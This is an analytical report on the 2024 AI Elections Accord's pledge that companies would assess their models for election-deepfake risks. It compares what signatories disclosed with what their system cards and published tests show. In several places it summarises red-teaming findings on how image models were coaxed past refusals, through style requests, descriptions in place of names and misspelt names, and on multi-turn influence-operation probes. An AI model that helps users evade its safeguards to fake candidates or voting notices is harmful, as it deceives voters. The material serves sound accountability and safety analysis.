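# The Munich AI elections accord's pledge to assess models for election risks: what the signatories disclosed

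## What the second commitment asked companies to do

The AI Elections Accord is a voluntary agreement in which technology companies promised to counter AI-generated fakes in the elections of 2024. They announced it at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. More than four billion people in over 40 countries were due to vote that year, and fakes had already reached some voters. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) describes robocalls that mimicked President Joe Biden's voice and urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. In Slovakia, fake audio of a liberal candidate discussing plans to rig the vote had spread days before an election.

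Twenty companies signed at the launch. The list published by MeriTalk (2024), a news site on government technology, includes companies that run social platforms (Meta, TikTok, Snap, X and LinkedIn), large technology firms (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Adobe) and developers of AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI, Inflection AI and ElevenLabs). The other five were the chip designer Arm, the security companies TrendMicro and McAfee, and two smaller firms, Truepic and Nota. The Munich Security Conference's own list, *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*, now has 27 names. Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr joined later. Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, appears on neither list.

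The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) sets out eight commitments. Signatories would develop technology for tracing where content comes from, assess their models, try to detect fakes on their platforms, respond to the fakes they found, share what they learned with each other, tell the public what they were doing, consult outside experts and support public education. Only the second commitment is about finding out what users can get a model to produce.

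The commitments ran "through 2024", but people still appealed to them before the US midterm elections of 2026. In March, US senator Mark Warner (2026) cited the accord in letters to AI companies, calling it imperfect but asking for public commitments ahead of the midterms. In June, *A Call to Tech Companies* (Verified Voting, 2026), signed by 24 civil society groups, urged companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the same measures for future elections.

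### The wording

In the second commitment, which is one sentence long, the signatories promise to assess "models in scope of this accord" for "the risks they may present" regarding deceptive AI election content. The assessments are meant to help them "better understand vectors for abuse", with the further aim of "improving our controls against this abuse".

The accord defines deceptive AI election content as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that either falsify how a candidate, election official or other central figure in an election looks, sounds or behaves, or mislead voters about when, where or how to vote. A cloned voice of a mayor conceding defeat would qualify, and so would a synthetic news clip announcing that the polls had moved to Wednesday. A general finding that a model is "safe", or that it rarely produces violent images, would be little help in judging whether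 it produces either kind of content.

The word "vector" in "vectors for abuse" comes from computer security, where it means the route an attacker takes. Here it means a particular way of getting a model to produce fake election content. A user might misspell a candidate's name to slip past a filter, describe the candidate without naming them, or start from a harmless photograph and alter it step by step. Rating an image generator "low risk" is therefore not enough, because the rating doesn't identify any of these methods.

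Controls are the measures a company uses to close those routes, from filters on requests to changes in the model's training. The sentence therefore describes a loop inside the company, which tests the model, learns how people could misuse it, and fixes what it can. The "we" who would better understand abuse are the signatories, and the sentence does not mention the public.

The second commitment is worded more firmly than the third and fourth, which only have companies "seeking to" detect and address fakes. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, remarked of that wording in Governing (2024) that "Seeking is one thing, doing is another". But several of the other commitments include examples of what a company might do, and the second has none, which makes it harder to judge. *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by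 the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, rated the signatories by comparing their claims with the actions and examples in the accord.

### Assessing, as opposed to blocking, labelling and detecting

The industry usually calls this sort of testing red-teaming. People or automated programs try to make a model produce harmful output and record what works. If an image generator refuses to make a picture of a candidate in handcuffs, for example, a tester might try again in another language or with an uploaded photograph. The accord does not mention red-teaming, and other methods would presumably count, such as running a fixed set of prompts through every new version of a model.

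Assessment is separate from the safeguards it is meant to improve. In *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, Harper (2024) describes two filters that block content. An input classifier checks the user's prompt for violations of the developer's policy, and an output classifier checks the finished image, video or audio before the user sees it. Harper also recommends that developers audit these filters ahead of elections and update them as new false stories emerge. An audit can provide information that a count of blocked requests does not. If a company reports that its filters stopped 100,000 requests for pictures of candidates, readers still can't tell how many requests got through. To find out, someone has to attack the filters and count how many attempts succeed.

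Labelling belongs to the first commitment. A watermark or signed metadata helps a viewer learn that a picture came from an AI tool, but it doesn't restrict what the tool can produce. The third commitment covers detection on platforms, which deals with fakes after someone has uploaded them. Those fakes may come from another company's model, so a social network could be excellent at detecting them without knowing anything about the weaknesses of its own image generator.

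Much of what companies announced around the time of the signing was of these other kinds. OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024) reported that Meta planned to label images from leading AI tools, that TikTok banned AI fakes of public figures in political endorsements, and that OpenAI did not allow political campaigning with its tools. These rules and labels may well have been based on tests of the models, but on their own they don't show that the companies ran any.

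### Which models count

The accord does not list the models it covers, so its scope has to be inferred from a passage on risk. That passage covers content that people create through signatories' "publicly accessible, large-scale platforms or open foundational models", and content that spreads on their large social or publishing platforms. It excludes models and demos for research, and those for "primarily business-to-business" use, on the ground that they present different risks. A launch statement from the Munich Security Conference (2024) adds that the commitments apply only where they are relevant to a company's services. For example, Arm, which designs processors and has no image generator, would not be expected to test one.

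The scope therefore depends on who can access a model and for what purpose, regardless of how powerful the model is. By contrast, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House secured from 15 AI companies in 2023 covered generative models more powerful than the frontier at the time, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The Munich approach seems better suited to election fakes, since an image generator well behind the frontier can still make a passable fake of a state governor.

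**A public image generator**, such as OpenAI's DALL-E, clearly fits the commitment because it makes images and the public can use it. The only unclear term is "large-scale", for which the accord gives no threshold.

An open-weight image model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The accord covers it as an open foundation model, and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, was among the first signatories. The accord's text includes the words "open foundational models", but an early article in Governing said, in a passage on the views of Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, that the accord does not mention open-source systems. Norden's underlying worry is still valid. Once people run a model on their own computers, its developer can no longer filter their prompts and, as the Brennan Center (2024) pointed out, cannot know how much bad actors are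 using it. Most of the useful controls have to be in place before release, so an assessment at that stage matters more for an open model than for one that stays on the company's servers.

The accord's definition of deceptive AI election content covers only audio, video and images, so it excludes chatbots that output only text. Even the part about misleading voters on when and how to vote applies only to content in those forms. Critics noticed this early. The Brennan Center's commentary objected that chatbots had already helped bad actors spread election misinformation, and Governing made much the same complaint. Chatbots can also mislead voters without any bad actor. In a 2023 study of Bing Chat, AlgorithmWatch's research group found that a third of the answers were wrong or invented. The group's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* (2024) covers 107,021 written answers that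 AI models gave in the summer of 2024 to 512 prompts about three German state elections, none of which would meet the accord's definition, even if false.

The omission has an odd result for companies such as Anthropic and Inflection AI, which O'Brien and Swenson describe as chatbot developers. Taken literally, the second commitment leaves a company with nothing to assess if its only product writes text. A developer that tested its chatbot's answers about polling dates did useful work, but the commitment did not require it. Such a test also cannot show that a company with an image or voice tool checked whether that tool could produce fakes.

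**A model sold to businesses** is out of scope if business use is its primary use. But one model often powers both a public app and a paid interface that other firms use to build their own products. The public app presumably brings the model into scope. It is unclear whether the company must then also consider what its customers' products allow. This matters in practice, since Harper wanted users to be able to report third-party apps that are built on a developer's model and break the developer's policies.

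The accord is hardest to apply to **an unreleased voice or video model**. Three months after the signing, CyberScoop noted that OpenAI was testing Sora, a model that turns written prompts into realistic video. In July 2024, Harper mentioned voice-cloning tools in testing that needed as little as 15 seconds of someone's speech, and advised developers not to release them. A model in closed testing is not on a publicly accessible platform, and a company could also call it a research demo, so on a strict reading the accord does not cover it until launch. But newly found weaknesses are easiest to fix in the months before launch, so a company that took the purpose of the commitment seriously would test then. If it launched the model during 2024, those tests would count as an assessment of a model in scope.

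### What an informative disclosure would state

Developers often publish a system card (or model card) with a new model, describing what the model can do, where it falls short and which safety tests it went through. A system card would be a natural place to report an election assessment, though a blog post or a letter would do as well. The wording of the second commitment gives a fair idea of what the report should contain.

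| Words in the commitment | What a disclosure would state |
| --- | --- |
| "models in scope" | The model tested, by name and version |
| "risks they may present" | The election risk, such as a candidate's cloned voice or a false voting notice |
| "Assessing" | The method: who tested, how, and with how many attempts |
| "vectors for abuse" | The result, including which kinds of attempt succeeded |
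| "improving our controls" | What the company changed afterwards |

To take an invented example, a company might write that its testers made 1,000 attempts to get the current version of its image generator to show real candidates in made-up scenes. Of those, 60 succeeded, mostly through misspelt names, and only five did so after the company changed the filter. These details would give an outsider something to dispute, which "We red-team our models for election risks" does not. A company has reason to withhold its most effective prompts, since publishing them would help forgers, but it can still describe a type of attack and give its success rate.

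This yardstick is an interpretation of the text that the signatories never agreed to. The accord sets no metric for an assessment, names no auditor and does not require companies to publish results, and within months critics were calling it unenforceable. Its only deadline was the end of 2024, so a company could have run its first test in December, after most of the year's elections, and still have complied. Some of this looseness was deliberate. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told O'Brien and Swenson that the accord was not trying "to impose a straitjacket on everybody".

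The sixth commitment comes closest to a duty of disclosure. It commits signatories to providing "transparency to the public regarding how we address" deceptive AI election content, for example by publishing policies, giving updates on research into the origin of content, and informing the public about "other actions taken in line with these commitments". Assessing a model is one of those other actions. In 2024 the Brennan Center asked each company for monthly reports that would include the results of its risk assessments, and argued that such reporting should in theory already follow from the transparency pledge.

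The sixth commitment's examples follow the words "for instance", and the Brennan Center's later appendix treats them as non-binding. A company could therefore publish its policy on political deepfakes, leave out its model tests, and reasonably argue that it had honoured the sixth commitment. It might also have honoured the second by testing thoroughly and keeping the results in-house. If a company said nothing about assessing its models, readers can conclude that it disclosed no assessment and that outsiders could not check one, but not that it failed to do one.

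## What companies said when asked to report

Signatories had three main occasions to report on the second commitment. Senator Warner wrote to them in May 2024, the accord's website published their updates that September, and the Brennan Center emailed them in December. Differences among the requests explain much of what companies did and did not write about testing.

### The three requests

Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent the letters on 14 May and asked for answers within ten days. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024) lists 26 recipients, every company now listed as a signatory except Zefr. Warner (2024) asked them nine questions about labels and metadata on AI content, public education, help for journalists and civil society groups, contact with candidates and election officials,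 detection tools, ways for victims of impersonation to report it, and information-sharing between platforms.

None of the nine questions was about whether a company had assessed its models. The fourth comes closest because it mentions "anticipating misuse of your products", but it is about what companies had discussed with candidates and officials. A company could answer every question in full without addressing the second commitment, so omitting it from a reply is weak evidence about whether the company kept it.

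Senator Mark Warner published 20 replies on 7 August. According to *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024), Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota did not reply. Microsoft's reply also covered GitHub and LinkedIn, which it owns. Some companies brought up testing unprompted, and Warner acknowledged that many had done "red-teaming and other pre-deployment testing". In the same statement, he complained of a "very concerning lack of specificity" about how companies enforced their policies, but he did not press them on the tests.

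In follow-up letters in March 2026, Senator Mark Warner urged AI vendors to take six measures, including content credentials, shared detection methods and reporting channels, but again left out model testing. His office named 17 recipients, among them Midjourney, which had never signed the accord.

The request for website updates was broader. The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) describes what companies did about all eight commitments between February and September. It contains 14 updates, so 13 of the eventual 27 signatories posted nothing, including Amazon, IBM, Snap, Stability AI and X. The updates follow no common format. Google grouped its answers on the first four commitments under one heading, so readers can't tell which of the items there (model cards, a use policy, red-teaming, watermarks, rules for advertisers) it counted as assessment.

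The Brennan Center's email was the most exacting of the three. The center asked for "specific actions", preferably with an answer for each numbered commitment. One complication is that it asked companies that had also signed the 2023 White House commitments about both agreements at once, and the first White House commitment is to red-team models for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. The Brennan Center later published the replies in a single file, which opens with one from Amazon's Ellen Schrantz (2025) and includes answers from 11 signatories of the accord.

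Google, OpenAI and Inflection went through the White House list item by item, but none of them did the same for the accord. Google linked to its September update, and Inflection didn't mention the accord. Most of what these companies wrote about testing therefore appears under a White House heading. One round of red-teaming can serve both pledges, but the White House wording gives biological and cyber risks as its examples, so a reader has to check whether each test covered elections.

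### Testing aimed at elections

Only Anthropic and Google described election-specific tests. According to the Brennan Center's summary, Anthropic's reply to Warner covered red-teaming for misinformation and in-house evaluations of political even-handedness, refusals, and resistance to producing disinformation or profiling voters. Anthropic's September update focused on Policy Vulnerability Testing, its term for probing how its models behave in one policy area, in this case elections.

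Meta also mentioned testing in September, saying in one sentence that it continued to fine-tune its models and to "conduct extensive red teaming exercises" with internal and external experts. The table compares the two statements with the yardstick derived from the second commitment.

| What a disclosure would state | Anthropic's update | Meta's update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | "Our models", with no names or versions | "Our AI models", with no names or versions |
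| The election risk | Misuse "in election-related contexts" | None |
| The method | Policy Vulnerability Testing before votes in India, South Africa, Mexico, France, the UK and the EU, with a published post on the methodology | Red-teaming by internal and external experts |
| The result | None in the update, but it mentions a public set of quantitative evaluations | None |
| What changed | "Improvements to our safety systems", without details | Continued fine-tuning, with no stated connection to the tests |

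Anthropic's statement was fuller than Meta's. It named the elections and referred readers to a published method, which outsiders can examine and criticise, though it named no model and gave no finding in the update itself. Because Anthropic's chatbot produced text, its tests went beyond what the accord strictly required. Meta's sentence gives readers nothing to look up and doesn't show that its red team tested for election risks.

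Google's account became more specific with each request. In June 2024 its vice-president for government affairs, Isakowitz (2024), told Warner about "AI-Assisted Red Teaming", a research technique in which Google trains AI agents to find a model's weaknesses by having them compete against each other. The description appeared in the answer to the question about labelling and had no connection to elections. In its September update for the AI Elections Accord, Google said it had "begun to proactively test systems" with the technique. In the emailed replies of January 2025, it reported "ongoing red teaming" of the limits on which election queries its chatbot Gemini would answer.

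In this last exercise, a tester would look for wordings that get Gemini to answer the kinds of election question Google had restricted. This would assess a control, as the commitment's closing words call for, but the control governs a chatbot's responses. Google also had an image generator, ImageFX, and a video model, Veo, whose output is much closer to the accord's definition of deceptive content. It said that red-teaming of its frontier models covers "misuse related to elections", which may well include fake pictures of candidates. It also helped launch a public competition, the Adversarial Nibbler Challenge, to find weaknesses in how image models handle harmful requests. But it did not describe an election test of any named image or video model, and it reported no results.

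### General safety testing

OpenAI described more testing than any other signatory, almost all of it in answer to the White House half of the Brennan Center's email. Its reply to Warner, from its vice-president of global affairs, Makanju (2024), dealt with the origin of content, usage policies and public education. The only testing that letter described was of a classifier that estimates whether a picture was made by DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator. That testing did not measure which images users can get DALL·E 3 to make. The September update mentioned no tests of the models either.

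In January 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had a standing network of outside red-teamers and that METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that evaluate AI systems, had assessed its advanced models, including GPT-4o and o1. More than 70 external experts had helped to assess GPT-4o. OpenAI used the weaknesses they found in early versions to build evaluations for later ones, which is close to the cycle of testing and fixing that the second commitment describes.

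The tests that OpenAI described were not clearly about elections. The risks it named were cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and "societal harms, among others". For DALL·E 3, its clearest case of a model covered by the pledge, the reply's one example is a test of whether the model could provide visual information useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI may also have tested whether DALL·E 3 would produce a fake image of Kamala Harris, but the reply doesn't mention it. In the part of the reply about the accord, OpenAI referred the Brennan Center to its earlier answers, "particularly our societal resilience and public awareness efforts", and did not single out its red-teaming. The reply does list the system cards that OpenAI had published, including those for DALL·E 3 and the video model Sora, where readers can look for more detail.

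Amazon's reply is less detailed. Schrantz reported "extensive in-house testing across a range of threat domains" for Amazon's Nova models, and work with other companies on red-teaming methods for weapons risks and "model deception capabilities". The last phrase most likely refers to whether a model misleads the people using or testing it, rather than to election deception. Schrantz mentioned neither elections nor the accord. Two of the Nova models generate images and video, so they could fall within the accord's scope, but Amazon announced them in December 2024, a month after the US election.

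Inflection had ignored the two earlier requests, so its email is its only report. In it, Inflection described internal red-teaming and a growing set of safety benchmarks, which measure how its systems perform against "potential misuse scenarios" and other threats. The email lists misinformation among the subjects that outside experts might test in future, but Inflection was still "exploring ways" to involve them.

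Stability AI told the Brennan Center that it had set up an internal red-teaming programme in June 2024 and regularly hired outside testers, to protect its models against "severe harms". Elsewhere in the same email, it gave election disinformation as an example of a severe harm. It is therefore reasonable to infer that the red team looked at elections, although Stability AI did not say so explicitly and listed the programme under the White House commitments. Snap told Warner about adversarial testing connected with its content policies for AI, but the Brennan Center's summary does not link this testing specifically to elections.

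These statements are decent evidence that the companies had people who knew how to attack a model. But testing whether a model will give instructions for a nerve agent involves different prompts and different models from testing whether one will produce a fake photograph of a governor stuffing a ballot box. Results from the first test are little help in predicting results from the second.

### Blocking, monitoring and detecting

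Some companies reported numbers or activities that look like assessments but aren't. The best known is OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for DALL·E images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the US election. The emailed replies list this estimate under the accord, with the label "Preventing deepfakes".

The figure shows that a safeguard was working at a considerable scale, but it isn't an assessment. Like any count of blocked requests, it leaves out the ones that succeeded. With the same number of refusals, roughly 2,500 images of these politicians got through if the filter caught 99 per cent of attempts, and about 62,500 if it caught 80 per cent. Successful requests are also the hardest to count from the logs, since one that describes Trump without naming him may never register as a request for Trump. Many of the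 refused requests were presumably harmless, such as those for a cartoon for a friend's birthday.

The Brennan Center accepted three of the 14 website updates as describing assessment, those of Anthropic, Google and ElevenLabs, and gave Meta partial credit. ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning tools, is harder to classify because it mainly described monitoring what its users made. In its update for the AI Elections Accord, it wrote that automated tools and human reviewers look for content that breaks its rules, and that it can trace a clip to the account that generated it. It was also expanding its automated blocks on cloning the voices of major candidates, and "actively testing new ways to counteract misuse".

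There is a case for counting abuse monitoring as assessment, because it shows a company real methods of attack, including some its own testers would not have thought of. But monitoring finds an attack only after somebody has carried it out, and only if reviewers notice. ElevenLabs did not report trying to clone a candidate's voice itself to see whether its block worked. It mentioned testing countermeasures but gave no details of the tests.

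TikTok's testing was less relevant to this pledge. It told Warner that it was developing and testing models to help it detect and moderate AI content uploaded to the platform, which belongs under the third commitment. For the AI effects that TikTok itself offers, it described labels but no tests. In January 2025 it added that it had found over 97 per cent of the videos it removed under one set of policies before anyone reported them. That percentage has the same weakness as OpenAI's refusals, since it leaves out the videos that TikTok never found. LG AI Research likewise reported excellent results for a method of detecting AI-generated images, but nothing about the risks of its own models.

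Before it set up its red-teaming programme, Stability AI offered Warner a review of its licences. The company concluded that ethical-use restrictions still covered some older versions of Stable Diffusion and that its acceptable use policy covered newer models. Because a licence only sets out permitted uses, the review didn't show what users were able to do with the models. The safeguards that Stability AI later described to the Brennan Center, such as prompt filters and checks for uploaded photographs of key politicians, apply only to requests made through its own interface.

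### Companies that reported no assessment

Arm, McAfee, Trend Micro and Truepic had no image, voice or video generator of their own to test, so their silence on this pledge is to be expected. NetApp and Zefr did not report on any of the three occasions, so they were silent on every other commitment too.

IBM, Intuit and X replied only to Warner, who hadn't asked about assessment, and they didn't volunteer anything on it. LinkedIn and GitHub could have reported on it in September, when updates were open to all eight commitments. Instead, LinkedIn described its labels and its ban on misleading synthetic media, and GitHub described new rules for projects that produce disinformation. Adobe's omission is more significant because Firefly, its family of image-generating models, is well within the accord's scope. Adobe's reply to Warner and its September update both concentrated on Content Credentials,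 its system for recording how an image was made. Adobe reported no test of what Firefly would produce when asked for a fake candidate, and the published file contains no reply from Adobe to the Brennan Center.

Microsoft reported at length on all three occasions but never mentioned assessing its models. Its September update describes work on other commitments, including more than 150 training sessions in 23 countries and awareness campaigns that reached over 350 million people outside the United States. It also describes attaching content credentials to images from Bing Image Creator, a public image generator and therefore clearly covered by the pledge to assess models.

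The wording of Warner's questions may explain why Microsoft left model testing out of its first report, but it can't explain the omission from its last. The Brennan Center had asked about each numbered commitment, and Microsoft discussed the request with its staff before replying in late January 2025. The reply covers credentials, grants, training and public campaigns. Microsoft may well have tested whether Image Creator would produce fake images of candidates during 2024, but none of its three reports mentions such tests.

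## What system cards and published tests show

Of the companies that posted updates for the AI Elections Accord in September 2024, only Anthropic referred readers to a published election test. That test shows how much a company can disclose, although it concerned a text chatbot. OpenAI's system cards for its image generators DALL·E 3 and ChatGPT Images 2.5 are closer to the accord's subject, but neither mentions elections.

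### Anthropic's tests in 2024

Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (June 2024) describes two kinds of test that build on each other. In the first, Policy Vulnerability Testing, outside experts question the model by hand. They and Anthropic choose a topic, such as voting procedures or attempts to target voters with disinformation. The experts then write prompts and try each one several times, starting with questions an ordinary voter might ask and moving on to deliberate misuse. Anthropic's earlier account of the programme gave requests for voter-suppression tactics as an example of misuse. The experts compare the answers with Anthropic's policies and meet with the company to decide what to fix first.

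Testing by hand is slow, so Anthropic also built automated evaluations. It gave a language model a handful of the experts' questions and had it write hundreds more in the same format. Anthropic could then put the whole set to several versions of its chatbot, Claude, within minutes. Some machine-written questions are irrelevant, however. From a set of more than 700 about EU election procedures, Anthropic checked a random 64 by hand and judged 89 per cent of them relevant. With a sample that small, the share of irrelevant questions in the full set could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 20 per cent.

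The experts found that an earlier version of Claude sometimes gave wrong or outdated answers about voter registration and voting requirements. Anthropic drew up about ten fixes and published results for two. It added Claude's knowledge cutoff, August 2023, to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. It then reported a 47.2 per cent improvement in how the model referred to that date when its information might be out of date. It also rewarded the model during training for sending people to authoritative sources, and reported a 10.4 per cent improvement in how often it did so. Anthropic also tightened its usage policy and added a banner offering US users a link to TurboVote, a voter information service.

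The two percentages are hard to interpret because Anthropic's text gives no starting rates and doesn't make clear whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. A 10.4 per cent improvement on a rate of 50 per cent could mean 55.2 per cent in the first case or 60.4 per cent in the second. The second comparison is between Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus, a newer model that differed in many other ways, so the extra training may not account for the whole gain. The first comparison better isolates the effect of the system prompt, since Anthropic also ran Claude 3 Opus without it.

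Both results concern voters who ask honest questions. Anthropic also had evaluations of how often Claude refused harmful election requests, including requests for text that could serve a disinformation campaign, but it gave no refusal rates in the post. The post covers the models, the method, the changes and some results, but little about the "vectors for abuse" that the second commitment was meant to uncover.

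Claude produced text, which the accord's definition did not cover, so even a complete set of refusal rates would have fallen outside it. Anthropic had begun this work in the summer of 2023, before the accord, and did not mention the accord in the post. It continued the work, and in a review of its 2024 election efforts it counted more than a dozen rounds of expert testing.

### OpenAI's image, voice and video models

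OpenAI published the *DALL·E 3 System Card* in October 2023, four months before the accord. It covers a model that could make the kind of image the accord is about. OpenAI had already given an early version of the model to a small group of users, who produced about 3,500 images containing public figures, sometimes without asking for anyone by name.

OpenAI's red-teamers found several ways to get misleading pictures out of the model. When it refused a request or produced something unconvincing, they could get around this by asking for a particular style, such as grainy security-camera footage. They could also get images of a public figure by using suggestive keywords instead of a name, and they obtained realistic images of political events that had never happened. They had less success forging official documents and judged other software more effective for that. These methods are vectors for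 abuse in the accord's sense, and OpenAI described them clearly enough for an outsider to try them.

OpenAI also measured how often its image system produced pictures of public figures, using two sets of 500 prompts. GPT-4 wrote the first set, which explicitly asked for public figures. With the early version, 2.5 per cent of the images showed one. OpenAI then added refusals, a longer list of blocked names, automatic rewriting of prompts and a filter on finished images, after which none did. (Zero in 500 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per cent.) The second set came from real requests in the trial that were likely to produce public figures. About 0.7 per cent of these (three or four prompts) still produced one. ChatGPT refused 33.8 per cent, the image system blocked another 29 per cent, and the rest led to pictures without public figures.

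The tests counted images of recognisable people, whether or not the images were deceptive. An image of the basketball player LeBron James as a jockey would count as a failure, but a realistic photograph of an unknown man stuffing a ballot box would not. OpenAI did not mention elections in the card and reported no test of false voting notices. The card dates from 2023, so it cannot show whether OpenAI assessed DALL·E 3 again after signing the accord. In slides for a California Senate committee, OpenAI (2024) described red-teaming as something it did before launching a new model, which for DALL·E 3 was before the accord.

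OpenAI had two other models that could have produced election fakes: Sora, which generates video, and Voice Engine, which creates custom voices. In its September update for the AI Elections Accord, OpenAI described both as non-public models "limited to small-scale research previews". By that description, they were outside the accord's scope.

### Other makers of image, video and voice models

Google, Meta, Amazon, Stability AI, Adobe, Microsoft and ElevenLabs all offered image, video or voice generators by the end of 2024. In their reports to Warner, the accord's website or the Brennan Center, none cited a published election test of such a model that included results. Google came closest by listing its model cards, but it presented them as a general aid to transparency and did not identify any card that covered election fakes.

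These companies' election statements had not filled the gap by the summer of 2026. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared what the main developers had published by June. Google's elections page covered watermarks and the rules for advertising and YouTube, but not the safeguards against making deceptive content with Gemini, the image generator Nano Banana or the video model Veo. Meta's statement did not mention safeguards for its own AI models, and Microsoft did not appear to have updated its commitments since the previous election cycle. ElevenLabs and Snap had election policies and some relevant safeguards.

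Bernard compared policy statements, which doesn't rule out test results in the technical documents for individual models. The comparison was also early, since several companies had published their main 2024 statements later in the year, as Bernard pointed out. OpenAI added to its own statement after the comparison, in October.

### OpenAI's newer image models

DALL·E 3's results soon stopped being a good guide to what ChatGPT could produce. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described a much more capable image generator, which could make photorealistic pictures, work from uploaded images and reliably include text. All three abilities would help a forger, who could start from a real photograph of a candidate or produce a legible notice with the wrong polling hours.

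OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) acknowledges that, without safeguards, greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including political ones. OpenAI tested two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with prompts designed to produce images that break its rules, and reported the results by category. The figures for the "Political" category are below, with the previous generator for comparison.

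| Outcome | Sunburst | Flare | ChatGPT Images 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe image | 90.4% | 90.8% | 89.4% |
| Unsafe image blocked | 9.2% | 8.5% | 9.6% |
| Unsafe image shown | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |

The last row gives the share of attempts that got past every safeguard. Sunburst's rate is about a third of its predecessor's, but OpenAI noted that none of the differences in this row was statistically significant. OpenAI did not state how many prompts were in the category, but all nine percentages fit a set of 282, in which case the three models let through one, two and three unsafe images respectively.

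It is also unclear how much of the "Political" category concerns elections, because OpenAI did not define it or give sample prompts. OpenAI put "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", where the rates were higher, at 1.64 per cent for Sunburst and 1.53 per cent for Flare. A fake photograph of a candidate taking a bribe could belong in either category. The card gives a better picture of how often the safeguards fail than the older DALL·E 3 card does, but unlike that card it doesn't describe which kinds of attempt succeeded.

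OpenAI later added a control aimed specifically at election fakes. In a 20 October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company said that requests for images of election interference, or images that might discourage voting, would now produce cartoon-like illustrations instead of photorealistic ones. This is a sensible response to what red-teamers had found three years earlier, when a change of style made a fake more believable. But OpenAI gave no figures on how often the system recognises such requests or how easily users can get around the control. The only model evaluation mentioned in the statement was of political bias in ChatGPT's answers, which is unrelated to fake images.

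### Anthropic's tests for the 2026 midterms

Anthropic published more election results than OpenAI in 2026, though it still had no image, video or audio generator. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, describes a test with 600 prompts. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for help with campaign material. Models had to refuse the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so all but once (99.8 per cent).

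The models did worse when Anthropic simulated longer conversations, in which a user works step by step towards an influence operation, such as a campaign with fake personas. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94 per cent of these tests and Sonnet 4.6 in 90 per cent. A near-perfect score on single requests therefore does not reliably predict how a model handles a user who works gradually. Anthropic said its released models have further monitoring and a system prompt to reduce the risk.

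Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. With their safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, two models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. A separate test, relevant to accuracy rather than misuse, checked whether Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms. Across more than 600 prompts, Opus 4.7 did so 92 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95 per cent.

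In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported election integrity scores slightly below those of Opus 5, though within the margin of error. It also reported that the new model had regressed in longer conversations about influence operations. The disclosure is useful to outsiders because it identifies a specific weakness in a named model before an election in which people would use it.

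The accord's commitments had expired by this time. Anthropic did not mention them in its April update, nor did OpenAI in its election statement or the card for Images 2.5.

Anthropic also examined how people were using Claude, analysing 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published in October. About 0.51 per cent were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.002 per cent contained requests that broke Anthropic's election rules. If the second rate applies to the whole sample, that is roughly five conversations. After the vote, Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) again described misuse as rare, although more than 5 per cent of US conversations on its consumer app on Election Day were about elections or voting. These figures are good evidence that few people openly asked Claude for help with election abuse, but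 weaker evidence of how Claude would respond to a disguised request.

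## How researchers and journalists judged the disclosures

The Brennan Center rated all 27 signatories in February 2025, a year after the signing. Its ratings give the best overview of what companies disclosed about assessing their models. But they depend on how fully each company reported, so they don't prove how well a company tested, and a company with a low rating may have done tests it didn't report. Other researchers tried some of the companies' tools themselves, which gives a partial check on the reports.

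### How the Brennan Center rated the companies

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) draws on the replies to Warner, the updates on the accord's website and emails that the center had requested. It rates each report on each of the eight commitments at one of three levels: "commitment met per self-report", partial satisfaction, and failure to report or no progress. A company with the lowest rating may therefore have acted on a commitment without reporting it.

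To earn the top rating, a company had to cover the full breadth of a commitment and describe specific actions. A company that mentioned a broad initiative without details got the middle rating. In its table of ratings, the Brennan Center listed "risk evaluations" and "existing identification methods" as evidence for the second commitment. "Existing identification methods" is vague and could include tools for detecting AI content, which belong under the third commitment.

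The researchers marked a commitment "not applicable" if the company said it did not apply, or if the company could not reasonably have fulfilled it given its products.

A company's composite score on each commitment is the best of its three ratings. This helped OpenAI, which mentioned neither risk assessments nor red-teaming in its first two reports and got the lowest rating both times. It earned "met" for its January 2025 email, and that became its composite score. The rule is reasonable, because a company that describes its tests once has disclosed them, but OpenAI's description came too late to inform anyone during the 2024 elections.

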